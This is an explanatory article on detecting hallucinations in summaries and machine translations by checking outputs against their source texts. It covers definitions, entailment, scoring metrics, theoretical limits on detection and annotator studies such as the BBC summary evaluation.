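# Detecting hallucinations in summaries and translations by checking them against the source

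## What a hallucination is when there is a source to check against

Automatic summarisation and machine translation programs both work from a given text, called the source. A hallucination is content in the output that the source does not support, such as a wrong first name in a summary of a news story, or a whole translated sentence with no connection to the original. Anyone who has both texts can look for hallucinations by comparing them.

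Extractive summarisers copy the most important sentences of the source unchanged, while abstractive summarisers write new ones. According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), abstractive summaries are more prone to hallucination because paraphrasing can introduce false information. An extracted sentence can still mislead out of context, but its words come from the source. Translation is never extractive. Nearly every word of a translation is in a different language from the source, so looking for matching words is of little use in checking it.

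### One news article and its summaries

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) sets out definitions that much later work on summaries builds on. It calls a summary hallucinated if it contains any span of words that the source document does not support. Paraphrases and statements a reader can infer from the document don't count as hallucinations. The definition does not cover the summary's quality, so a dull sentence about a minor detail is not a hallucination if the source supports it.

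Maynez and colleagues use the example of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, a British member of parliament who had just won an online primary to become the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article names Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. They show the one-sentence summaries that five summarisation systems produced from it.

One system wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan, London and the office of mayor all appear in the article, but nothing in it makes Khan a former mayor. This is an intrinsic hallucination, one that misrepresents or wrongly combines information in the source. Another system produced "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". There is no Nigel in the article, so the name is an extrinsic hallucination, content added from outside the source. (UKIP, a rival party, does come up, in a sentence about voters whom Goldsmith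 hoped to reach. Its leader at the time was Nigel Farage, which is probably where the first name came from.)

A third system dated the election to 2016. The article doesn't give the year, so "2016" is also extrinsic, but it is correct. Maynez and colleagues call information that is true but absent from the source a factual hallucination. This case is borderline because the article says Johnson would step down "next year", and a reader who knew the publication date could have worked out the year. Whether "2016" counts as a hallucination depends on whether the date line is part of the source.

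The same sentence also mentioned a Conservative MP named "Zac Goldwin", who does not exist, and described him as bidding to become Labour's candidate. The summary was still false despite its one true addition, which is a reason to attach these labels to spans of words rather than whole summaries. Only one of the five systems limited its summary to a claim the article clearly supports, that Goldsmith "has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election".

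The BBC's summary also contained "2016". The human-written summaries in this dataset are the opening sentences of the articles, where journalists include background knowledge that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Maynez and colleagues defend adding such knowledge, in machine summaries too, provided the result is factual with respect to the document and the background knowledge together. They also report that researchers had no consensus on this, and their annotators judged most of the machines' additions to be false.

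A factual hallucination can be intrinsic. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and, separately, the office of the President of the United States, without connecting the two. A journalist who writes "President Obama" is factually correct but has combined information from the source in a way the source does not support.

That case also shows that the meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have shifted. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the reading that later became standard, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. The two readings usually agree. But "President Obama" contradicts nothing in the imagined article, so it is intrinsic only on the earlier reading. "Nigel" arguably changes from extrinsic to intrinsic, since the article gives the man's first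 name as Zac. Counts of intrinsic and extrinsic errors from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same reading.

### Faithful and factual

An output is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. It is factual if it agrees with real-world facts. Qi, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation*, illustrate the difference with a short passage about the singer Taylor Swift. The passage misnames her album *1989 (Taylor's Version)* as *1988 (Taylor's Version)*. It also mentions her boyfriend, the American football player Travis Kelce. Four summaries of the passage cover every combination of faithful or unfaithful and factual or nonfactual.

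| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the source** | Her album topped vinyl sales (no title given) | Her album *1988* topped vinyl sales |
| **Unfaithful to the source** | Her album *1989* topped vinyl sales | Kelce plays for the Cincinnati Bearcats |

Neither property implies the other. A summary that copies "1988" matches the source but misinforms the reader. Correcting the title to "1989" helps the reader but departs from the source, so a source-only check (one that treats the source as the sole evidence) will flag the correction as an error. Whether the correction is an error depends on what the summary is for. A lawyer needs a summary of a witness statement to keep the witness's mistakes, while someone reading about pop music would rather have the right album title.

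### How the word spread

The current use of "hallucination" came from translation. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material". The term comes from psychology, where it means a perception without an outside stimulus. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) justifies borrowing it on the grounds that hallucinated text resembles such a perception. The text reads fluently and seems to rest on something real, so people have trouble spotting it at first glance. The term soon spread to summarisation and related tasks. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collects definitions from the research literature, and most of those from 2019 and 2020 define hallucination in relation to the input, with wordings such as "not grounded in the input" or unfaithful to the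 source.

Translation researchers define hallucination more narrowly than summarisation researchers do. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) places hallucinations "at the extreme end of translation pathologies" and describes them as rare when the input is ordinary and undisturbed, whereas summarisers produce them often. One reason it offers is that translation is a more closed-ended task. The difference in definitions may also explain part of the gap. A single invented first name is enough to make a summary hallucinated, but most translation researchers would probably call a single wrong name a mistranslation and reserve "hallucination" for detached translations, which are wholly or partly unrelated to the source sentence.

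Chatbots then began answering questions that come with no source. In 2023 the Cambridge Dictionary added a new sense of "hallucinate", in which an AI "produces false information" (University of Cambridge, 2023). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) likewise defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In its example, a chatbot was asked for the title of one researcher's doctoral dissertation and gave three different answers, all wrong. A checker who sees only the question and an answer has nothing to compare the answer with, so someone has to find the dissertation.

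Both senses are still in use, and the same sentence can be a hallucination in one but not the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose a different definition, which reserves the word for wrong answers that a model gives with confidence. They found that only 35% of the recent hallucination papers they audited define it that way. A published "hallucination rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

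### What it takes for a source to support a sentence

All of these definitions depend on the word "support", which researchers usually define as entailment. In linguistics, one sentence strictly entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. Language-processing research uses a looser definition. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) quotes the annotator instructions for an early dataset, under which the text should fully entail the hypothesis (the sentence being tested), but an inference that is "very probable (but not completely certain)" still counts.

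In one of Poliak's examples, the statement that a team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries entails that it interviewed more than 60,000 adults in 14 countries. In another, the statement that Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player for Germany does not entail that he is a Wimbledon champion. He is one, but a reader can't learn that from the statement, just as a reader can't learn "2016" from the Goldsmith article.

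Many datasets use three labels. If the source describes a woman talking on the phone while standing next to a dog, "a woman is on the phone" is entailed, "a woman is walking her dog" is neutral, and "a woman is sleeping" is a contradiction. Both the neutral and the contradictory sentence fail a source-only check, since the source supports neither. Under the looser standard, two careful annotators can disagree about how probable an inference must be before it counts as supported, and they would probably disagree about "President Obama".

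A source should entail its summary, but the reverse can't hold because a summary leaves things out. This makes entailment useless as a test for omissions. Maynez and colleagues point out that any document entails its own first sentence, so a program could earn a perfect score by copying only that sentence. A translation and its source should entail each other, because a translation should neither add nor drop anything.

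### Scoring a checker

Suppose a checker goes through 100 summaries, of which 20 contain a hallucination. It correctly flags 15 of those 20 and mistakenly flags 8 of the other 80, for a total of 23 flagged summaries.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors, here 15 out of 23, or 65%. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. A checker that flags more items will usually have higher recall and lower precision.

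Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, comes to 87%. That sounds good until one notices that a checker which never flags anything would score 80%. The problem is worse in real test collections. *SummaC* (2021), a benchmark that combines six sets of summaries with human labels, includes one set in which about 91% of the summaries are consistent with their sources and another in which fewer than 7% are. Always guessing the commoner label would look excellent on both. The benchmark therefore uses balanced accuracy, which scores the bad and the good summaries separately and takes the average:

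$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Here TP is the number of bad summaries the checker flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of good summaries it passes, and FP is the number it wrongly flags. The checker in the example catches 75% of the bad summaries and passes 90% of the good ones, which average to 82.5%. The checker that never flags anything gets 0% and 100%, which average to 50%, the same as a coin toss.

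Balanced accuracy can make a checker look more useful than it is when errors are rare. If the same checker, with the same two rates, goes through 1,000 translations, 20 of which are hallucinations, it catches 15 of them and raises 98 false alarms among the 980 sound translations. Balanced accuracy is still 82.5%, but precision has fallen to 13%, so nearly seven out of eight alarms are false.

Most checkers return a score rather than a yes or no, so somebody has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of good items wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under this curve summarizes the checker's performance in one number that doesn't depend on the threshold chosen. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page, explains the area as the probability that a randomly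 chosen positive case, here a summary with a hallucination, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect ranking.

Suppose two of the bad summaries get suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three of the good ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a bad summary with a good one, and the bad one scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the area for these five summaries is 5/6, or about 0.83. Using the scores to flag summaries still requires a threshold. *SummaC* sets a separate one for each of its six datasets using held-out labelled examples, but people who run a checker on their own summaries seldom have any.

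## Why a supplied source should make detection easier

A checker who has the source can settle questions that a fact-checker has to leave open. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of large databases of facts, describes a hypothetical database that lists 500 songs by Bob Dylan. If the list doesn't include the national anthem of Vanuatu, the right answer to whether Dylan wrote it is still "don't know", because the list may be incomplete, even though the claim is implausible. But if a summary of a magazine profile says that Dylan wrote the anthem, and the profile doesn't support this, the checker can mark the claim as a hallucination without knowing who wrote the anthem.

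### The argument

A source check relies on a fixed, finite text that the checker already has. Facts about the world change, which is why *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) includes a time index on world knowledge in its formal description of hallucination detection. A claim about who is mayor of London can be true one week and false the next, but an article from 2015 will always support the same claims about Sadiq Khan.

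With the source available, the checker also needs to judge only whether the source supports a sentence, not whether the sentence is true. This test works even for a summary of a novel, which describes invented events.

Checking a free-standing claim also requires a search for evidence, and the check is only as good as the evidence found. *Large Language Models Hallucination* describes detection methods that retrieve evidence as extremely sensitive to the quality of the outside knowledge. A supplied source removes that dependence, but the checker still has to find the relevant passage. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) had two graduate students label 2,044 summary sentences and found that locating the relevant passage in the document was the slowest part. They built a tool that highlights likely passages. Unlike a web search, though, this search has a natural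 end because it covers only one document.

The largest advantage of having the source is probably that a checker can count a claim as a hallucination when the source doesn't support it. When a web search finds nothing about a claim, the claim may still be true. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedic claims generated by a language model, requires its automatic fact-checker to label a claim "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence doesn't mention it. Without this rule, a naive judge confuses the two and inflates the number of false claims. A source check doesn't need the rule because it only tests whether the source supports the claim.

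Logicians distinguish two ways to interpret missing information. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives the example of a record which states that a piece of software passed its tests but not whether anyone approved it for release. Under the open-world assumption, its approval status is unknown, while under the closed-world assumption it has no approval, because any approval would have been recorded.

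A source check resembles the closed-world reading, but its conclusion is weaker and therefore less likely to be wrong. It shows only that the record doesn't support the sentence "the software has approval", which is correct even if the approval exists. Similarly, the Goldsmith article doesn't support "2016", although the election did take place that year. The weaker conclusion is also less useful to someone who wants to know what is true.

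### The two tasks in symbols

Write $D$ for the source, $c_1, \dots, c_n$ for the claims in an output, and $D \models c$ for "$D$ entails $c$". The output is free of hallucinations if

$$D \models c_i \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

For free-standing claims, the standard is $W$, the full set of facts about the world. Nobody has $W$, and as Qi and colleagues note, world knowledge is difficult to collect comprehensively. The checker gathers some evidence $R$ instead and chooses among three verdicts:

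$$\text{verdict}(c) = \begin{cases} \text{supported} & \text{if } R \models c \\ \text{refuted} & \text{if } R \models \neg c \\ \text{insufficient} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If everything in $R$ is true, $R$ is part of $W$, and whatever $R$ strictly entails, $W$ entails too. The reverse doesn't hold. When $R$ fails to entail a claim, the missing fact may lie in the part of $W$ that nobody retrieved. In a source check $R$ is the whole of $D$, so "not entailed" is as firm a result as "entailed". (Under the looser standard, which accepts very probable inferences, even a "supported" verdict on a free-standing claim is provisional, since new evidence can undercut a probable inference.)

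### One direction for summaries, two for translations

A summary only has to follow from its source. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs a language model to pass a summary sentence only if the document directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. One of Ding and colleagues' examples comes from a news story about a Russian Su-24 warplane. According to the story, officials opened the jet's "black box" in Moscow on Friday in front of journalists and diplomats, and F-16 fighters had shot the jet down on 24 November. The summary sentence includes only that the box was opened in Moscow on Friday and that the jet was shot down on 24 November.

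The checker can break the summary into claims about the jet, the date of the shooting, and the place and day of the opening. The story entails all of them. The summary leaves out the F-16s and the diplomats, which the test allows. If it had described the F-16s as Turkish, it would have been true but would have failed a check against those two sentences.

Some omissions mislead readers. The scoring guide in *HumaniBench* (2025), a set of tests for models that handle both text and images, allows a missing minor detail but penalises omissions that misrepresent the source. One-way entailment can't detect misleading omissions. For example, if a minister called a report false and later withdrew the remark, a summary that mentions only the accusation still follows from the source.

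For a translation, entailment has to hold in both directions. Padó, Galley and colleagues proposed this test in *Robust Machine Translation Evaluation with Entailment Features* (2009) and pointed out that it catches both deleted and inserted material. They compared each machine translation with a human translation in the same language. The same logic applies when comparing a translation with its source, although the checker then has to work across two languages. The table adapts their example to a French source, "Trois travailleurs humanitaires ont été enlevés par des pirates."

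| English output | Source entails output | Output entails source | As a translation | As a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three aid workers were kidnapped by pirates. | Yes | Yes | Correct | Faithful |
| Three aid workers were kidnapped. | Yes | No | Omission | Faithful |
| Three aid workers were kidnapped by Somali pirates. | No | Yes | Addition | Hallucination |
| Three aid workers were kidnapped by soldiers. | No | No | Wrong content | Hallucination |

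Programs estimate entailment as a probability, so they need a way to combine the two directions. Khobragade, Patel and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Translation Evaluation Using Bi-directional Entailment*, who also compared translations with human ones, convert each probability $P$ into odds and multiply:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P_f}{1-P_f} \times \frac{P_b}{1-P_b}$$

Here $P_f$ and $P_b$ are the forward and backward probabilities. If both are 0.95, the score is 19 × 19 = 361 before normalisation. If the translation leaves out the pirates and $P_b$ drops to 0.1, the score falls to about 2. However, because odds have no upper limit, a very high probability in one direction can outweigh a low one in the other. A translation with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.1 scores 111, while one with 0.9 in both directions scores only 81.

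Khobragade and colleagues also found that their score penalizes translations that are only more general or more specific than the human version, and that human judges don't always agree with the penalty. Even good translators can't be expected to achieve strict equivalence. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) cites earlier findings that translated text can be more explicit and less ambiguous than the original. Some of this is explicitation, in which a translator deliberately spells out what the source leaves implicit, and some is required by grammar. For example, a French translation of "my cousin" has to specify whether the cousin is male or female, which the English doesn't.

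Human raters often use a graded scale instead. Under the rating guide in *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project on translation for 1,600 languages, raters compare source and translation sentence by sentence. They give the lowest score to pairs that share very little detail and may be about different topics, which also describes many detached translations.

### Can a program detect hallucinations at all?

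Some theorems appear to rule out automatic detection. They mostly concern a different problem, though part of the difficulty carries over to source checks.

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) represent the truth as an unknown set of statements, $K$, from a countable list of candidate sets. A detector receives true statements from $K$ one at a time. It can look up whether any statement belongs to any candidate set, and whether the language model under test produces that statement. After each new statement from $K$, the detector guesses whether the model ever produces anything outside $K$. It succeeds "in the limit" if its guesses are right from some point on, even if it can never identify that point.

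They prove that such a detector exists exactly when a program could identify $K$ among the candidate sets from the same examples. Learning theorists have known for decades that identifying the set this way is impossible for most collections of sets.

A small case shows the difficulty. Number all possible statements 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that either all of them are true or only the first $n$ are, for some unknown $n$. The model under test produces all of them. Show the detector statement 1 over and over. Sooner or later it has to guess that the model hallucinates, since statement 1 may be the only true one. Then show it statement 2 until it makes that guess again, then statement 3, and so on. If all the statements are in fact true, the detector will see every one of them and still make infinitely many false accusations. (Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which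 the candidate sets are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. They describe it as impossible, but it isn't, because the smallest number in the stream eventually identifies the set. The theorem doesn't depend on the illustration.)

Detection becomes possible if the detector also sees false statements labelled as false. It can then wait until it sees a statement labelled false that the model produces. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable collection. Their proof assumes that every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label, so it doesn't show how many labelled errors a real detector needs.

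Their model has no source, or even a prompt, so applying the theorem to source checks is an inference. In the theorem, the detector can test a statement against any candidate set but isn't told which set is correct. A source seems to remove this main obstacle because it fixes the correct set as whatever $D$ entails. Checking a summary also requires a verdict on only a few sentences, which is a much smaller task than deciding whether a model ever hallucinates.

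The obstacle may return when a program has to learn what counts as support. If we treat each pair of source and summary as a single statement, a checker trained only on faithful pairs is in the same position as the detector trained only on true statements. Karbasi and colleagues believe their results extend to models with prompts, but leave the proof to future work.

Detection has a further limit that no source can remove. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites work that uses the halting problem, among other arguments, to prove that no computable model can verify truth universally. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, and no program can solve it in every case. So no checker can correctly judge every pair in which the source is the full text of a program and the summary is "this program eventually stops". News articles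 and patient records rarely involve problems of this kind, so the limit probably matters little in practice.

OpenAI's paper on why language models hallucinate relates a model's errors in writing to its errors in judging. It sets up a classification task called "Is-It-Valid", in which half the items are valid responses and half are errors picked at random from the plausible wrong ones. The language model itself acts as the classifier, accepting a response if it gives that response a probability above a certain threshold. If the training text contains no errors, then

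$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} - \delta.$$

The left side is the model's rate of generating errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its rate of misclassifying responses. $\mathcal{V}_c$ and $\mathcal{E}_c$ are the valid and wrong responses to a prompt $c$, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is usually small after initial training. A question about a birthday has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is about 0.005. If $\delta$ is zero, a model that misclassifies 30% of birthday claims must get at least 59% of birthdays wrong when it answers.

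The paper concludes that generating valid text is harder than judging it, but its theorem only sets a lower bound on the generator's error rate. It doesn't guarantee that a separate judge will be accurate. The classification task also uses random errors, while a real checker has to catch a capable summariser's mistakes, which are likely to be subtler.

A source removes one cause of error that the paper analyses. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, that never appeared in its training text, but it can read the date in a source that states it. Other errors can occur even when the model has the text it needs. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the question contained the word. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, counts letters reliably.

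### What would break the argument

The argument holds only if the checker has everything the writer was entitled to use. This condition fails if the summariser saw an article's date line and the checker didn't, or if the checker receives only one of three source documents. To support a negative claim, the source must also be a complete record of the relevant events. For example, "The board made no decision on pay" follows from the minutes of a meeting only if the minutes record every decision.

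Belardinelli and colleagues tested whether language models can apply such a rule when the prompt states which kinds of fact are complete. Mistral Medium 3.5 got about 96% of all 960 questions right. But it got only 57% right when just some kinds of fact were complete and the missing fact was of a complete kind. On those questions, it often answered "unknown" when the correct answer was "false". Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right, so the questions are probably sound.

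The user also has to accept the source as the standard. This condition fails for the misnamed Taylor Swift album, and it can fail when programs run in a chain, each working from the previous one's output. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) argues that an early error in such a chain will pass every later check, because each output agrees with its immediate input. Suppose one program mistranslates "no fever" in a doctor's letter as "fever", and another summarises the translation. The summary is faithful to the translation, but comparing it with the original letter would expose the mistake. If the doctor had written "fever" by accident, comparing the summary with the letter would not reveal the error.

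Support also has to be a determinate matter, with one right answer for each claim. One article in Ding and colleagues' collection reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963. A summary turned this into winning the Masters Tournament. Golf fans know that the winner gets a green jacket, but the article doesn't explain it. Ding and colleagues put such sentences in a separate category, "Out-Dependent", for claims that the document entails only in combination with outside knowledge:

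$$D \not\models s \quad \text{and} \quad (D \cup E) \models s$$

Here $s$ is the sentence and $E$ is knowledge of the world, excluding knowledge of the language. About 9% of sentences fell into this category, averaged across the models that wrote the summaries. The definition still requires judgement, since a golf fan might regard "green jacket" as ordinary vocabulary.

Ambiguous wording also makes checking harder. One summary described a factory as "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move. Studies of human checking can measure how often annotators disagree over such cases.

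The remaining premise is that the checker understands both texts. According to *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), any such check requires an evaluator that can understand both the source and the statement being checked. For translation, the checker must know two languages. Detectors that compare numerical representations of meaning can perform worse in languages with little training data, according to *Large Language Models Hallucination*.

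Models can also misunderstand a source when only one language is involved. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave language models scientific claims together with the evidence. Some of the false claims were correct in their most prominent part but wrong elsewhere, often in how several facts fitted together. On clinical trial reports, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87% of ordinary false claims but only 74% of this kind. GPT-5.4 rejected 94% and 89%. Giving the models a list of the relevant facts didn't consistently improve their results, but explaining how the facts fitted together helped. A supplied source mainly saves the checker from searching for evidence, which wasn't the main difficulty in these tests.

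## What people find when they compare summaries with their sources

Maynez and colleagues measured how often summarisers hallucinate by having people compare 2,500 one-sentence summaries with the BBC articles they came from. They chose 500 articles at random and used five summaries of each, four written by programs and one by the journalist who wrote the article. Three trained annotators read every pair, marked each span of words that the article didn't support, and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. The annotators were under strict instructions to ignore the summary's other qualities.

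All four programs are obsolete, so the percentages below are only of historical interest. A summary counts as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common.

| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Hallucinated but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.6% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.4% |
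| Transformer trained from scratch | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 4.6% |
| Transformer pretrained on general text | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | Not checked |

A perfect check against the source alone would therefore have rejected about three quarters of the journalists' own sentences, mostly because they added background knowledge. The overall rate was similar for journalists and programs, but the intrinsic rate was lower for journalists, who seldom misstated what their articles said. The programs were trained on thousands of journalists' sentences with such additions, so they probably learned to add information without having the knowledge to do it correctly.

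The unanimity rule is strict. For a second round, which assessed truth, the researchers took every machine summary with at least one marked hallucination, or 1,869 out of 2,000 (93%). The unanimous shares in the table add up to only about 1,531 summaries (77%). Presumably, only one or two annotators had marked the remaining 338 or so.

In the second round, three annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether each summary was true. The pretrained transformer did best, but only about one in nine of its hallucinated summaries was true. This probably understates how many of the added details were true, since a single false detail made the whole summary false. Maynez and colleagues left the journalists' sentences out of this round because they presumed they were true.

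To measure agreement, they used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if annotators assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was between 0.67 and 0.73 for hallucinations and between 0.88 and 0.91 for truth. The higher agreement on truth seems to count against the idea that support is easier to judge than truth, but the truth task was also less demanding. It required one yes-or-no verdict on a sentence that was already under suspicion, while the hallucination task required annotators to pick out the exact words and choose among three labels.

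Maynez and colleagues also compared the human labels with automatic scores. A program that estimates whether the article entails the summary had a rank correlation of 0.431 with faithfulness and 0.264 with factuality, where 1 is a perfect match. The best score based on word overlap with the journalist's sentence had correlations of 0.197 and 0.125. It makes sense that the entailment score correlated better with faithfulness than with factuality, since the program checked the summary only against the article.

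### Kinds of error

"Intrinsic" covers many different mistakes. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) divided errors into seven types and paid online workers to classify the errors in 2,250 machine summaries of news articles. They illustrate the types with a short passage reporting that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. The passage also lists the steps in making that vaccine and reports that scientists don't expect a COVID-19 vaccine this year. The last column gives the share of faulty summaries that contained each type. The shares add up to more than 100% because one summary can contain several types.

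| Type | Example of the error | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The regulator approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 | 36% |
| Out of article | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine | 27% |
| Circumstance | The regulator approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014 | 13% |
| Grammar | A sentence too garbled to have a clear meaning | 12% |
| Predicate | The regulator rejected the Ebola vaccine | 10% |
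| Coreference | "They say", when the summary hasn't mentioned any scientists | 10% |
| Discourse link | Human trials come first, then sequencing the virus | 3% |

Only "out of article" errors correspond to extrinsic hallucination. Coreference and discourse errors involve the connections between sentences, so a checker that looks at one sentence at a time can easily miss them. They also seem to persist longer than other errors as programs improve. BART, one of the two best systems in the study, had coreference errors in a third of its faulty summaries.

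The error rate depends heavily on the kind of summary. A model design that can copy words from the article produced errors in 27% of its summaries for a CNN and Daily Mail collection, where good summaries stay close to the article's wording. The same design produced errors in 97% of its summaries for the BBC collection, where good summaries depart further from that wording.

Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 92% of BBC summaries produced by the same four programs that Maynez and colleagues had studied, compared with about 77% in the earlier study. The two sets of articles overlap at most partly, but most of the gap is probably due to different counting rules. Pagnoni and colleagues decided by majority vote, while Maynez and colleagues required unanimity. Pagnoni and colleagues also counted as errors any sentences too ungrammatical to check.

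Summarisers have improved a great deal since then. In Ding and colleagues' collection, 15% of summary sentences were unfaithful overall, and most of those contained fabrications rather than contradictions. The rate was 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6% for GPT-5 and 32% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The summaries averaged about five sentences. If errors occurred independently at a rate of 6% per sentence, about 27% of five-sentence summaries would contain at least one.

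### How far annotators agree

In the FRANK study, three workers judged whether each of 4,942 sentences contained an error, and on average 91% of them agreed with the majority. That means they split two to one on about 27% of sentences, and any two of them agreed on about 82%. The published kappa of 0.58 implies that two workers would have agreed on about 57% of sentences by chance, because most sentences had no errors.

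Workers agreed less about the type of error. On sentences that all three considered faulty, kappa was only 0.39. They often confused predicate errors with out-of-article errors, because it can be hard to tell whether a sentence misstates something in the article or adds something that isn't there. Coreference errors were the easiest to overlook. When two workers marked one and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all about 70% of the time. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that people who have just read the article fill in the missing name without noticing.

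People also find it harder to agree on where an error is than on whether there is one. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same summaries, and the F1 score between their marks (which combines precision and recall) was at most 0.20 on a stricter count and 0.34 on a looser one. Two professional fact-checkers agreed more closely in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024), with an F1 of about 0.67.

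Annotators can reach high agreement. For *LongNovel* (2026), a test collection of summaries of Chinese novels, two researchers followed written guidelines and reached kappas between 0.82 and 1.00, depending on the type of hallucination. They were specialists and had to explain each decision, which may explain their agreement better than the material does.

A study in which annotators were given no source gives some idea of how much a source helps. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked medical professionals, students and AI researchers to look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of passages, slightly more than in FRANK. But Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient similar to kappa, was only 0.15, because most of the agreement was on passages that neither annotator had flagged.

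The difference is clearest in how often workers agreed on errors. When one FRANK worker flagged a sentence, a second also flagged it about 70% of the time, a rate calculated from the published figures. For the medical answers, the rate was about 23%. This supports the idea that a source makes errors easier to agree on, but the comparison is rough because the medical answers were long and their errors were rare and subtle, whereas FRANK's older summarisers often made glaring mistakes.

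### Sentences that careful readers judge differently

Some disagreements come from carelessness, but others arise because a sentence is faithful on one reasonable reading and unfaithful on another. One article reported that a boy's parents had rescued him from a pit. The summary added that they "jumped in", which is a natural guess but isn't in the article. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* uses this example to introduce a scheme of 16 kinds of ambiguity. Professional linguists applied it to 770 sentences from meeting summaries and found 131 of them (17%) ambiguous. Of the ambiguous sentences, about 29% involved unstated reasoning like the parents' jump, another 29% had more than one meaning, and 34% took information out of context or merged separate points. The linguists agreed fairly well on which sentences were ambiguous (kappa of about 0.73).

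Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for ambiguity in 14 existing benchmarks, not all of them about summaries. They took 1,749 pairs of a document and a statement and used language models to pick out 344 whose labels looked doubtful. Two of the researchers then read each of these, spending about four minutes per pair, and agreed on only 52.4% in the first round. After a second look, they judged 159 pairs ambiguous and 117 mislabelled, or 9.1% and 6.7% of the original 1,749.

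The most common cause of ambiguity was missing context, such as a document that gives only a surname when the statement has the full name. Other cases depended on vague wording, outside knowledge (such as whether the "Red Devils" are Manchester United) or rounding, as when a document gives 1000.3 and the statement says 1000. The true share of ambiguous pairs is probably higher than 9.1%, since nobody read the pairs where the models' labels matched the existing ones. The researchers had also discarded about 42% of their original material because a language model classified the statement as unclear or impossible to verify on its own.

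Ding and colleagues put fewer than 1% of sentences in their "Ambiguous" category, but much of the difference between the teams' results comes from how each defined its categories. Ding and colleagues put sentences that need outside knowledge, such as the one about the green jacket, in a separate "Out-Dependent" category. Another 13% of sentences are implied by the document but not stated in it, and these count as faithful. In one case, an article said that Eugene had been awarded the 2021 athletics championships and that Osaka had "also" won the 2007 event without a bidding process. The summary said that this was not the first such award. The linguists might well have called some of these sentences ambiguous because they rely on unstated reasoning.

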